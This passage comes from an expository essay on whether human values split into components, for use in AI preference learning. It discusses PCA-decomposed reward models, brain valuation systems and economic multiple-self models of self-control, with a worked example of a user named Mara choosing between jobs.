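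*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same mathematics to the comparisons used to train language models. The researchers call their method Decomposed Reward Models. A language model represents each response as a long list of numbers (2,048 in the smallest model they used). For each of about 550,000 comparisons, they subtracted the numbers for the rejected response from those for the chosen one. They then ran PCA on all the differences. Each principal component serves as a "head" that gives every response a separate score.

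To fit a new user, the method takes a few of that user's comparisons and measures how badly each head predicts them. If head i has an average loss of Lᵢ, its weight is

kᵢ = exp(−Lᵢ) / Σ exp(−Lⱼ)

where the sum covers all the heads. The user's overall score for a response is the weighted sum of the heads' scores. A head that gives both responses the same score has a loss of about 0.69, so even a perfect head can get at most twice its weight. The weights reflect how well each head predicts the user's choices on its own, which isn't the same as how much of one thing the user would give up for another.

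Luo and colleagues tested 100 heads on two benchmarks: RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and RPR, which includes categories such as humour and scientific rigour. They fitted the weights with 15 comparisons per category on RewardBench and five on RPR. The table shows how often each method predicted the preferred response:

| Benchmark and model | Single trained head | Random heads | PCA heads |
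|---|---|---|---|
| RPR, Gemma-2B | 71.4% | 77.1–84.8% | 90.0% |
| RPR, Llama3-8B | 84.4% | 82.3–87.5% | 93.1% |
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | 73.3% | 78.6–78.7% | 81.4% |
| RewardBench, Llama3-8B | 87.1% | 85.7–86.8% | 88.5% |

The random heads are the fairer comparison, because the single head wasn't adapted to each category. On RPR with Gemma-2B, the better set of random heads achieved nearly three quarters of the improvement, so much of the benefit came from having many heads to reweight. PCA still did better overall in every test. With a language model that hadn't been trained to score responses, PCA heads reached 79.6% on RPR and random heads only 63.0%.

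The "users" in these tests were benchmark categories, not people. One always preferred the funnier response, for example, and another the more scientifically rigorous one. The tests therefore didn't measure how well the method would handle someone like Mara, who cares about several things at once.

The first head had the highest overall accuracy of any single head, which suggests that it measured something like general quality. Later heads were more specialised, but they didn't correspond one-to-one with values. With Gemma-2B, one head best predicted both humour and user-friendliness, and another best predicted both storytelling and linguistic creativity. With Llama3-8B, different heads did best. Luo and colleagues interpreted the heads by checking which scored highest in each category, and they acknowledge that they didn't examine the heads individually.

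A more fundamental reason to doubt that the heads are components of anyone's values is that PCA finds the main ways in which the paired responses differ, regardless of which ones people prefer. If every annotator had made the opposite choice in every comparison, each difference would have changed sign, but the covariances and the principal components would have stayed the same. Preferences enter when the method fits the weights, and through the earlier training of any model that had already learned to score responses.

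Luo and colleagues give a mathematical argument linking PCA to preference learning, and they describe the link as approximate. They assume that the differences average zero. For small scores, the quantity that preference learning maximises is then roughly −log 2 − v/8, where v is the variance of the scores. This quantity is highest when the variance is lowest, so the argument supports using the last principal component rather than the first. Support for the method therefore has to come from its results.

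Those results make the method promising for predicting preferences from very few examples. But the choice of heads also affects the aggregate. If the weights were unrestricted, any rotation of the full set of 2,048 heads could express the same preferences, because it spans the same space. The fitting rule, however, allows only positive weights that add up to 1, so rotated heads would generally give the same user a different overall ranking.

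## Valuation systems in the brain

A brain system would be a physical part of Mara, whereas a factor that describes how people differ may not correspond to anything inside her. If separate systems evaluated income and craft, we could count her components roughly as an anatomist counts organs. Neuroscientists have evidence that the brain works out the value of an action in more than one way, but much of it concerns different ways of pursuing the same reward, so it doesn't show that a person has more than one value.

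### Modules and three proposed systems

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known account of cognitive modules in 1983. A module in Fodor's sense handles one kind of input, works quickly and automatically, and has little access to what the rest of the mind knows. For example, two lines in a visual illusion can still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal. Neuroscientists often use "module" more loosely, for any part of the brain that does a particular job and can keep doing it when other parts fail.

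Rangel, Camerer and Montague (2008), in *Neuroeconomics*, review evidence for three kinds of valuation system:

- Pavlovian systems assign value to a small set of responses that evolution has prepared, such as approaching food or avoiding danger. Animals can learn to make these responses to new cues. Pigeons, for example, learn to approach a light that predicts food.
- Habit systems learn by trial and error how valuable an action is in a given situation. A smoker's desire for a cigarette after a meal is an example.
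- Goal-directed systems predict what an action will lead to and evaluate that outcome, as people do when they choose a dish at a new restaurant.

Rangel and colleagues include Pavlovian responses in their account of valuation, even though these responses look more like reflexes than choices. They do so because other systems can interrupt the responses, which suggests that the responses have something like a value that competes with the values of other actions.

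The systems can assign different values to the same action. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food and has just eaten until it is full. A goal-directed system gives pressing the lever a low value, because the rat doesn't want food now. A habit system still gives pressing the lever the high value learned when the rat was hungry.

We can't yet tell from this list how many systems Mara has. Rangel and colleagues say that researchers still debate how many systems there are and what they are like, and that the three categories may not match separate parts of the brain. There may be several Pavlovian systems, and other researchers have proposed an additional system based on memories of particular episodes. Rangel and colleagues also leave open whether moral considerations and long-term goals enter through these systems or through undiscovered ones, and this uncertainty could apply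 to how Mara values family and craft.

### Two ways to learn what an action is worth

Model-free learning is the usual mathematical account of habits. The learner stores a value Q for each action in each situation and corrects it after every experience:

new Q = old Q + η × (r − old Q)

Here r is the reward that followed the action, and η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. The difference in brackets is called the reward prediction error. If the action leads to further choices, the learner adds the discounted value of the next step to r. The learner records how rewarding the action was, but not what it led to.

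Model-based learning is the corresponding account of goal-directed choice. The learner stores what each action leads to and what each outcome is currently worth, and uses both to calculate an action's value when it has to choose.

The two methods come apart when an outcome loses its worth. Suppose Mara's employer gives a bookshop voucher to anyone who works late on a Thursday. A voucher is worth 10 to her and an evening at home is worth 6, so after many Thursdays both methods favour working late. Then the bookshop closes for good, but the employer keeps handing out vouchers. With η = 0.2, the values change as follows:

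| Worthless vouchers received | Working late, model-free | Working late, model-based | Going home, both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 0 | 6 |

A model-based Mara goes home as soon as she hears the news, while a model-free Mara works late on three more Thursdays before the stored value falls below 6.

Both methods value a usable voucher at 10, a useless one at 0 and an evening at home at 6. They recommend different actions only because the model-free action values are out of date. After enough Thursdays, the two methods recommend the same action again.

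*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* explains how researchers test animals for habits. They first train an animal to work for a particular food, then make the food unattractive by pairing it with something unpleasant or letting the animal eat too much of it. Finally, they test whether the animal still works for the food. They don't deliver any food during this test, so the animal can't learn from new experience. Animals work less for the food after brief training, but keep working for it after extensive training.

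### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task to detect both kinds of learning in the same person. Each trial began with a choice between two symbols. One symbol led to one screen (pink) 70% of the time and to another (blue) 30% of the time. The other symbol did the reverse. Each screen offered two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying out money. These chances drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so people had to keep learning.

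The unusual trials distinguish the two kinds of learner. Suppose someone picks the symbol that usually leads to pink, lands on blue instead, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat the first choice because a win followed it, while a model-based learner becomes more likely to switch to the symbol that usually leads to blue. If the win raises the model-based learner's estimate of the blue screen's value by 0.10, its estimate for that symbol rises by 0.07 and its estimate for the chosen symbol rises by only 0.03.

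Seventeen adults each did 201 trials, and as a group they showed both the model-free and model-based patterns. They were more likely to repeat a first choice after a win, but the effect of winning also depended on whether that choice had led to its usual screen. Individually, 14 people showed the model-free pattern and 10 showed the model-based pattern, including seven who clearly showed both. When Daw and colleagues fitted a weighted mixture of the two methods to each person's choices, the median weights were 61% for model-free learning and 39% for model-based learning.

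They also recorded brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, reflected both methods, whereas the standard theory held that this region signals the prediction errors of a separate model-free system. People whose choices were more model-based tended to have more model-based signals there, with a correlation of about 0.5. Daw and colleagues concluded that their results "challenge the notion of a separate model-free learner". The experiment therefore supported two ways of calculating value but cast doubt on the idea that each has its own place in the brain.

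### Muddled models

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare came to doubt even the behavioural evidence. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they describe using a two-stage task to study habits and finding that rewards sometimes made people less likely to repeat a choice, in a way that neither method could explain. They decided that people must have misunderstood the task, so they rewrote the instructions as a story that gave a reason for each unusual outcome.

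The new instructions greatly increased the weight on model-based learning. Feher da Silva and Hare's 2018 poster reports results for two versions of the story, one about magic carpets and one about spaceships, with 45 participants in total. The median weight was 0.76 in one version and 0.79 in the other, compared with 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 in a replication with 206 people.

In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated people who used only model-based learning but had false beliefs about the task. Some believed that one of the first symbols was unlucky and halved the value of whatever came next. The standard analysis wrongly classified these simulated people as mixing model-based and model-free learning. Feher da Silva and Hare concluded that people who understand the task show little if any simple model-free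 influence. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), they had also shown that small changes to the design can make purely model-free learners look model-based.

Later evidence is mixed. Another team gave the magic-carpet instructions to 59 people and again found a mixture of both methods, even after excluding those who failed questions about how the task worked. In a second group of 59, the symbols stayed in fixed positions, so people could link each one to a particular movement. This group was somewhat more likely to repeat rewarded choices, as a habit theory predicts, although the fitted weights hardly changed.

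Castro Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) tested people on a similar task before and after explaining its structure. At first most people repeated rewarded actions, and only a minority worked out the structure from experience. The explanation made their choices much more model-based. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, people with alcohol use disorder also mixed the two methods, with an average model-based weight of 0.63. The weight was unrelated to the severity of their disorder, which is surprising if it measures a general tendency towards habit. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) found that the demands of the environment guide which method people use.

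These results don't rule out model-free learning in people, but the balance between the methods depends on the instructions, the screen layout and the demands of the task. Clearer instructions for a game wouldn't change Mara's values. Even conclusive evidence of two systems in this task wouldn't show two values, because both methods are ways of winning the same money.

### Are there two kinds of process?

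The two-step task is part of a wider tradition of dual-process theories, which divide the mind into a fast, automatic part and a slow, deliberate part. In 2018 David Melnikoff and John Bargh criticised this tradition for treating four distinctions as one: whether a mental process is conscious or unconscious, intentional or unintentional, efficient or effortful, and controllable or uncontrollable. These allow 16 combinations, but dual-process theories include only two. Typing, for example, is efficient but intentional, and a persistent worry is conscious but hard to control. If these features don't reliably occur together, finding that Mara's reaction to a job is fast doesn't establish that it is unintended or that it came from a distinct part of her.

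*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* points out that the brain areas proposed for habits and goal-directed choice can resemble those proposed for automatic and controlled processing, although researchers have used different behaviours to study each pair. The paper offers a single explanation for the dual-process pattern found in many studies. In its simulations, an agent tries to earn rewards while keeping the description of its own behaviour short. The agent develops a simple process for routine cases and a more complex one for exceptions, and both serve the same reward. If that explanation is right, we should expect two processes even in an agent with only one value.

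### Delayed rewards

Choices between earlier and later rewards are a better candidate for two systems with different aims. Many people would take $10 today over $11 tomorrow, but would rather have $11 in a year and a day than $10 in a year. One formula that fits this pattern gives a reward u its full value if it is available now, and a value of β × δᵗ × u if it comes after a delay t. The factor β reduces the value of every delayed reward by the same proportion, and δ reduces it further as the delay grows. If β is 0.8 and we ignore δ over a single day, the $11 tomorrow is worth $8.80, so the person takes the $10. When both rewards are at least a year away, β reduces both, so the person prefers the $11.

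In 2004 a team of neuroscientists and economists proposed that β and δ reflect different brain systems. They scanned 14 people choosing between a smaller, earlier sum and a larger, later one. The sums ranged from $5 to $40, the delays went up to six weeks, and the two payments were always at least two weeks apart. When the earlier payment was available the same day, several regions connected to the dopamine system became more active, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active regardless of the delay, and more active when the decision was difficult.

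The relative activity of the two sets of regions also varied with people's choices. The lateral prefrontal and parietal regions were more active than the dopamine-related ones when people turned down immediate money for a larger sum later, but the two sets were similarly active when people took the immediate money. This seemed to support economic models that treat one person as both a patient planner and an impulsive doer.

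Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*, offered a simpler explanation. They used people's choices to estimate how much each person valued each delayed reward. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex tracked these subjective values. These are among the regions that the 2004 team had linked to immediate rewards.

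A single value signal can explain why such regions respond more strongly to money available today. Suppose a two-week delay reduces the value of $20 to $15.60 for Mara. A region that tracks how much she values the money will be more active when the $20 is immediate, even if it has no special role in impatience. In Kable and Glimcher's experiment, the immediate option was always $20, so changes in activity from one choice to the next had to come from the delayed option. A system that responds only to immediate rewards shouldn't have been affected by changes in the delayed option.

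This is strong evidence against an impatient system in those regions. It doesn't rule out a contribution from the lateral prefrontal cortex, which could help produce the single value signal instead of competing with it. fMRI correlations also don't show which activity causes a choice. The dispute has limited bearing on how to divide Mara's values, because both experiments concerned money and neither tested for separate evaluations of income, family and craft. Even two separate systems would only have given her two ways of valuing income over time.

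### A common currency

If one signal can represent both immediate and delayed money, it may also represent everything else a person cares about. *Representations of Value in the Brain* describes the economic idea behind this, that a decision-maker compares all options on a single scale of value, or "common currency". In a 2012 review, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued that brain imaging supports this idea, because overlapping parts of the medial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex (the region just above the eyes) track the value of different kinds of reward.

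Recordings from single neurons provide more direct evidence. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* reviews findings that some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex respond to the value of offers. Some also respond to an odour that an animal associates with a juice, and this response declines once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. This response therefore reflects how much the animal wants the juice, not just which juice it is.

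However, a region can carry information about value without being responsible for choices. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports the finding in its title from experiments on rats. It also notes that many orbitofrontal neurons don't seem to represent value separately from other information. But according to Rangel and colleagues, people with damage to the medial orbitofrontal cortex have trouble choosing consistently between rewards.

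*Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* describes similarly conflicting evidence in the wider literature. Electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex can bias choices, but damaging or inactivating it has produced inconsistent results. Researchers have also found value signals in the medial prefrontal cortex, the striatum and the thalamus, and interfering with those regions affects choices too. The brain may therefore compare options across several regions.

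Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv went further in 2021 and argued that the brain may not compute values on a common scale at all. An animal could learn directly which action to take, or compare two options feature by feature, without giving either an overall score, and its choices might still look as if it had scored them. More valuable options also tend to attract more attention and prompt more vigorous action, so brain activity that seems to represent value may instead reflect attention or vigor.

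The outcome of this debate matters for value learning. If Mara's brain puts family time and income on one scale, her exchange rate between them would be a physical fact, and her hesitation over jobs A and B might reflect noise in the comparison. If it compares options without a common scale, there may be no such rate. But even a common scale wouldn't show how many components her values have, just as a weighted sum doesn't.

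### Why a brain might be modular

Computer simulations suggest why a brain might evaluate different needs separately. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* explains that the resources ordinary reinforcement learning requires grow exponentially with the number of things the learner has to track. For example, if five objects can each be in one of ten positions, a single learner that tracks them all faces 100,000 possible situations, while five modules that track one object each face ten situations each, or 50 in total. However, a module that tracks only one object can't learn how that object interacts with the others.

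*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (Dulberg et al., 2023) compared two kinds of agents that had to keep several bodily variables, comparable to hunger and thirst, close to their ideal levels. Modular agents had a separate learner for each need, which estimated how good each action was for that need alone. A modular agent added up its learners' estimates and took the action with the highest total. The other agents had a single learner, which received one overall measure of how well all the needs were met.

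The modular agents did better than the single learner when the environment changed and as the number of needs increased. They also explored more, because an unmet need could take over an agent's behaviour and send it somewhere new, whereas the single learner needed a separate rule to make it explore. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the same advantages may explain why people have often described themselves as having several selves.

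These simulations give some support to Wentworth's conjecture that evolution favours subagents, but for a different reason. Wentworth's subagents each have a veto, whereas these modules add up their estimates, so the others can outweigh a low estimate from one. The simulations show only that such a design is useful, not that human brains have it. The researchers also chose the modules' needs by deciding in advance which variables the agent had to regulate. A brain with separate modules for food and water could still evaluate income and craft together, or not divide up a career at all.

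The modular and single-learner agents had the same overall task, so an agent can be modular purely for efficiency. But each module in these simulations ranks actions by its own standard. Modules for thirst and hunger rank destinations differently even when both have perfect information, unlike the two methods in the voucher example.

### Systems and rankings

A brain can therefore have more or fewer valuation systems than rankings. Two systems can estimate the same ranking in different ways, as model-free and model-based learning do. One system can also hold several rankings. Mara might use the same planning system to work out which job is best for her family, which pays best and which has the most satisfying work. Rangel and colleagues describe a dieter who is offered dessert in an unfamiliar situation, where no habit applies, so the conflict between taste and health lies within goal-directed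 evaluation. They suggest that two goal-directed systems might be involved, but one system that evaluates the dessert by two standards would produce the same conflict.

*Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* explains that different systems control behaviour at different times, so one person's valuations can vary with conditions. Some of this variation reflects different values, and some reflects different methods or out-of-date information. An assistant that observed only the inconsistent choices could easily confuse these cases.

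Mara's late Thursdays are a simple case of the second kind. After the bookshop closes, her habit still ranks working late above going home, but only because she used to want the vouchers. If she would stop as soon as she noticed, counting the habit as a component would give weight to a reward that no longer exists. While the vouchers were still worth having, it would also have counted her desire for them twice, once in her plans and once in the habit.

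But if she has come to enjoy the quiet office, working late has its own reward, which a well-informed planner would take into account. The assistant could find out by asking her to imagine the evening in detail, without the voucher, and say whether she would still want to stay. A brain scan that identified the behaviour as a habit wouldn't settle this, since people can value their habits.

Some learned reactions are also closer to values than the voucher habit is. *Models of morality* gives the example of pushing a person, which has a low stored value because it has usually led to bad outcomes. A model-free system would keep that low value even in a rare case where pushing someone did more good than harm. Some people would regard their reluctance in that case as a mistake, and others as respect for the person they refused to push. The same learning process could produce the reluctance in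 both groups.

Suppose job C involves flying twice a month and Mara is afraid of flying. She knows flying is safe, and she wishes the fear didn't influence her. A Pavlovian system, which *Models of morality* describes as producing automatic withdrawal from unpleasant stimuli, could explain why the fear persists. Unlike the voucher habit, the fear doesn't depend on a false or outdated belief that the assistant could correct.

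The fear produces a ranking with A and B tied above C. If the assistant adds this to her other three rankings and uses the Borda count, A and B each have four points and C has three, so the fear removes C from a three-way tie. If Mara disowns the fear, the result is affected by something she doesn't want to be guided by.

The assistant shouldn't ignore the fear completely, however. Two frightening flights a month would be unpleasant, and Mara may care about that even though she rejects the fear as a judgment of the job. Her planning system can treat the distress as a consequence of taking C and weigh it against the satisfaction of the work. The assistant would then count the distress, which she might consider a minor drawback, without also counting the fear as a separate evaluation of the jobs. Brain evidence might show that her reluctance works like a reflex, but she would still have to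 say how much the distress matters to her.

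## Economic models of several selves, and which selves count

A fear or a habit can influence which job Mara chooses, but it can't make plans. Some economists have divided people into selves that can. Each self has its own aims and possible actions, and it can choose what to do by predicting what another self will do. Mara's ranking of the jobs by income only places B above A, whereas a self that wanted B might accept the offer before her other selves could object. Models with several selves help to explain why people restrict their own future choices. But a model with one self can explain much of the same behaviour, and the models differ on what would make the person better off.

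### Why people give up options

People sometimes remove options from their own future choices. Someone who always chose by one fixed ranking would have no reason to do this, since they could ignore the options they didn't want. *Temptation* (Lipman and Pesendorfer, 2011) describes an experiment by Marco Casari on choices between $100 and a later payment of $110. About 65% of participants were willing to wait for the $110 only when both payments were far off. Of these, 61.5% accepted a free chance to commit to waiting, but only 17.9% did when committing cost $2. In a separate field experiment, 28.8% of bank customers chose a savings account that locked up their money until a set date or until they reached a target, although it paid no extra interest.

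In the 1950s the economist Robert Strotz explained this kind of behaviour by treating a person as a series of selves, one for each point in time. Suppose Mara's morning self wants to spend the evening reading with her children, but her evening self would rather watch short videos on her phone. If the morning self expects this, it can leave the phone at the office.

Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed in 1981 that the conflicting selves exist at the same time. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Richard H. Thaler* (2017), which explains why Thaler won the Nobel prize in economics, describes their model. A "planner" cares about the person's whole life, and a "doer" cares only about the present. The planner can use willpower to hold the doer back, which is unpleasant, or can impose rules such as keeping no alcohol at home. Thaler and Shefrin compared the planner to an employer who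 must get good work from an employee with different interests.

Their model predicts that a compulsory pension will raise a person's total savings, because it produces savings without requiring willpower. Later evidence supports this prediction, though total savings would also rise if people failed to adjust their other savings because they weren't paying attention. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, argues that the evidence as a whole fits a model of a planner and a doer better than a game between selves at different dates. One of Shefrin's objections is that such a game requires people to do careful strategic reasoning quickly and without effort.

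### The cost of self-control

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, made the cost of willpower explicit. Their model has one long-run self, who cares about the present and the future, and a series of short-run selves, one for each period, who care only about the present. All the selves agree on how enjoyable each option would make the present. In each period, the long-run self can change what the short-run self wants, at a cost, before the short-run self acts.

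Under fairly general assumptions, the outcome of this game is the same as if a single person had solved one decision problem. In the simplest version, that person picks the activity with the highest value of

enjoyment now + later benefit − γ × (most enjoyment available now − enjoyment now)

The last term is the cost of self-control, and γ measures how hard self-control is for the person. Suppose reading with her children gives Mara a benefit of 4 tonight and 5 later, while watching videos gives her 6 tonight and nothing later. At γ = 1, reading is worth 4 + 5 − (6 − 4) = 7.

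| γ | Reading, phone at home | Videos | What Mara does | Reading, phone at the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6 | Reads | 9 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | Reads | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | Watches videos | 9 |

At γ = 1, Mara reads whether or not the phone is there, but she is still better off leaving it at the office because then she has nothing to resist.

Fudenberg and Levine's savings example shows how much a long-run self can gain by acting early. A person with all their wealth at hand saves a share δ / (1 + γ(1 − δ)) of it in each period, where δ measures patience and γ measures how difficult self-control is. If δ is 0.9 and γ is 2, they save 75%. If they instead decide at the bank how much cash to take out, before there is anything to buy, they save 90%, as they would if self-control took no effort.

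The cost of self-control may also rise faster than the temptation. Fudenberg and Levine discuss an experiment in which people memorised a number and then chose between chocolate cake and fruit. When the desserts were in front of them, 63% of those memorising seven digits chose cake, compared with 41% of those memorising two digits. When people saw only photographs, the figures were 45% and 42%. Fudenberg and Levine infer that memorising and self-control draw on the same limited resource, so each further bit of self-control costs more than the last. They acknowledge that a constant γ would fit these results equally well if it were higher for people with more to remember. A 2016 replication in 23 laboratories also weakened the idea that self-control gets used up, finding almost no such effect.

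A third option can distinguish the two kinds of cost. Suppose Mara's phone also has a game that gives her 8 tonight but leaves her exhausted, with a later effect of −5. If γ is 1, the values of reading, videos and the game are 5, 4 and 3, so she still reads. If the cost is instead half the square of the lost enjoyment, the values are 1, 4 and 3, so she watches videos. Without the game, both formulas give the same values as before, and she reads. Under the squared cost, an observer would therefore need two different rankings to explain her choices with and without the game, even though only the amount of enjoyment she had to resist changed.

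### One preference over menus

*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) uses a single preference, rather than a second self, to explain why people avoid temptation. In its example, a person would rather have a vegetarian lunch than a hamburger when asked in the morning, but craves the hamburger at lunchtime. This person's preference ranks menus as well as meals. They can rank a vegetarian restaurant above one that serves both meals because having the hamburger on the menu makes lunch worse even when they don't order it.

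The central assumption is an axiom called set betweenness. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B. An ordinary person who is never tempted satisfies this axiom, because they judge a menu by its best option and so value the combined menu exactly as much as A. The axiom also allows two other patterns. If A contains only reading and B only videos, the possibilities for Mara are:

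| | Reading only | Both | Videos only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tempted | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Tempted, but resists | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Gives in | 9 | 6 | 6 |

Together with completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, set betweenness holds exactly when the value of a menu A has the form

U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y can each be any option in A. The function u gives the value of an option when it is the only one available, and v measures how tempting it is. The person chooses the option with the highest u + v, and the cost of self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting option and the one they choose.

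The rows of this table match the values from Fudenberg and Levine's formula when γ is 0, 1 and 2. Here u is the total of present enjoyment and later benefit, and v is γ times present enjoyment. At γ = 1, u + v is 13 for reading and 12 for videos, so Mara reads. Subtracting the highest v, which is 6, from 13 gives 7. Fudenberg and Levine point out this connection and say their model could equally describe one self with two interacting subsystems. In 2002, Roland Bénabou and Marek Pycia did the reverse and rewrote Gul and Pesendorfer's theory as a model of a planner and a doer. Mara's behavior with her phone therefore could not show whether she has one self or two.

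The two theories differ slightly on what can tempt a person. Gul and Pesendorfer allow a person to be tempted by something they wouldn't enjoy, as a smoker might be, whereas Fudenberg and Levine tie temptation to present enjoyment. Set betweenness may be too strict. Gul and Pesendorfer mention that temptations could accumulate, so that a phone with videos and a game would be worse for Mara than a phone with either alone. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* that the axiom rules out plausible kinds of temptation, including some that matter in applications.

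Even if we accept several selves, their number depends on how the model divides time. In *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, Fudenberg and Levine (2011) found that most of the experimental data fit a short-run self that lasts one day, though anything from a day to a week seems reasonable to them. A year of Mara's life would then contain 365 short-run selves if each lasts a day, or 52 if each lasts a week. In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) found that the standard model's predictions change too much when a modeller adds periods in which nobody does anything. The problem disappears if the short-run self cares a little about the future, but the number of periods is still the modeller's choice rather than a fact about Mara. If an assistant gave each short-run self a vote, the result would depend on that choice.

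### Hot, Cold and Ego

In the models above, one self plans and the other acts. *Allocation among multiple selves* (Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2025) instead makes the planner, Ego, separate from the two selves with conflicting preferences, Hot and Cold. Ego divides the person's resources between Hot and Cold, and each spends its share. Ego cares only about a weighted average of their utilities and has no preferences of its own about what they buy.

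We can adapt their numerical example to a weekend on which Mara has ten free hours for videos and for practising her craft. Cold wants four hours of videos and six of practice, and Hot wants seven and three. Both selves experience the whole weekend, whichever of them chose how to spend each hour. If Ego lets Cold control between three and six hours, Cold spends all of them on practice, because Hot will supply more videos than Cold wants. Hot spends the remaining hours on videos, because Cold will supply more practice than Hot wants. With equal weights, Ego does best by giving Cold about four and a half hours, so Mara watches videos for about five and a half.

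Liu and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Neither Hot nor Cold gets its preferred combination, and each chooses a more extreme one than it would if it controlled everything. An observer who saw only Hot's hours would wrongly conclude that Hot had no interest in practice, when Hot wants three hours of it.

But we can't observe which self the hours belong to. We see only a weekend with five and a half hours of videos, and one person whose utility was the average of Hot's and Cold's would have planned the same weekend. Liu and colleagues accept that their model reduces to the standard one if Ego cares about the activities directly and can choose them. Their reason for preferring three selves comes from psychology rather than from the choices. Psychologists from Freud onwards have described an executive part of the mind that can act only through other parts.

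### Are the parts agents?

Fudenberg and Levine begin their 2006 paper with a remark by the writer McIntosh that self-control is paradoxical unless the mind contains more than one "energy system". Describing these systems as selves has practical advantages. It suggests strategies to look for, such as rationing one's own cash, and it lets researchers use introspection and evidence about the brain to choose between formulas. (The brain evidence that Fudenberg and Levine cite is the 2004 study of immediate rewards, which Kable and Glimcher later reinterpreted.)

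Sceptics in AI alignment accept that a mind has specialised parts but doubt that the parts are agents, or that calling them agents helps to predict anything. The economic models give the sceptics some support. Fudenberg and Levine's short-run selves never plan. Each makes a single decision by taking whatever it likes best at that moment, so a ranking of tonight's activities would describe it just as well. Hot and Cold must respond to each other, but Liu and colleagues say that simple trial and error could produce those responses.

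We could justifiably call a part of Mara an agent if it did something that a ranking couldn't do. For example, an impulsive self that looked ahead might persuade her in the morning that she needed her phone at home for work. People do make such excuses, but a single person who was ambivalent about giving up the videos could make them too. In the planner-doer and dual-self models, only the planner or the long-run self needs foresight, and one person who knows her own weaknesses could play that role. So although these models describe self-control well, they are poor evidence that Mara contains several agents.

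### Which desires deserve weight

Suppose Mara asks her assistant whether to delete the video app. The models give different answers, even where they predict the same behaviour:

| Model | Is Mara better off without the app? |
|---|---|
| Selves at different dates | No clear answer, because the evening self loses |
| Long-run and short-run selves | Yes, according to the long-run self |
| One preference over menus | Yes |
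| Hot, Cold and Ego | No, because even Cold wants some videos |

Gul and Pesendorfer stress that a person who always gives in to temptation behaves the same way in their theory as in Strotz's, but that removing the temptation clearly benefits the person only in their theory. Fudenberg and Levine judge welfare by the long-run self because it shares the short-run selves' view of the present and also considers the future. They admit that the right standard is less obvious when the selves disagree about the present as well.

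Philosophers have looked for a more general standard in endorsement, a person's approval of their own desires. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt distinguished desires for things from higher-order desires, which are about one's other desires. His best-known example is an unwilling addict, who wants a drug but also wants to refrain, and wants the desire to refrain to prevail. For Frankfurt, the addict identifies with the desire to refrain, and the craving acts on them almost like an outside force. An assistant designed around this view would help the addict refrain.

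Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a higher-order desire is only another desire. If Mara's desire to do good work needs support from a second desire, it is unclear why the second doesn't need support from a third. Frankfurt had said that a decisive commitment ends the series, but Watson thought this arbitrary. He proposed separating what people value, meaning what they judge worth doing, from what merely motivates them. This seems closer to how people deliberate, since Mara is more likely to ask which job is worth taking than which of her desires she would like to have.

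In the same decade, the economist Amartya Sen suggested that people can rank entire rankings. Mara could say which of the six rankings of her jobs she would most like to act on, which comes next, and which she can't compare. This allows for degrees of approval, and nobody has to count her components, since she could approve of an overall ranking directly. But the method quickly becomes impractical, because ten jobs have more than 3.6 million possible rankings. Watson's question also applies here, because we still need a reason to give her ranking of rankings the final say.

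In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed an approach based on choices instead of attitudes. Roughly, they count option x as better for someone than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. If the person's choices between x and y vary with circumstances, the rule usually ranks neither above the other. It requires unanimity, like the rule behind Mara's incomplete preference, but across circumstances instead of considerations.

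If the addict refuses the drug on calm mornings and takes it after seeing a reminder of it, neither option is better by this test. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude choices that are mistakes, but the evidence that they are mistakes has to come from something other than the choices. Their 2004 model of addiction gives a reason to exclude the choices made after the reminder. As Fudenberg and Levine describe the model, the addict sometimes enters a "hot mode" and takes the drug whether or not the "cool self" wants it. Without exclusions, the test counts the drug as better if the addict always takes it.

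Endorsement is harder to use as a test when someone disowns a sincere wish. Suppose Mara's parents taught her that pride in one's work is vanity. She loves her craft and is happiest when doing it well, but she is ashamed of caring about it and wishes she didn't. With craft included, the three options tie. If the assistant drops craft because she is ashamed of it, the Borda count gives B three points, A two and C one, so B wins.

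| Test | The addict's craving | Mara's wish to do her craft |
|---|---|---|
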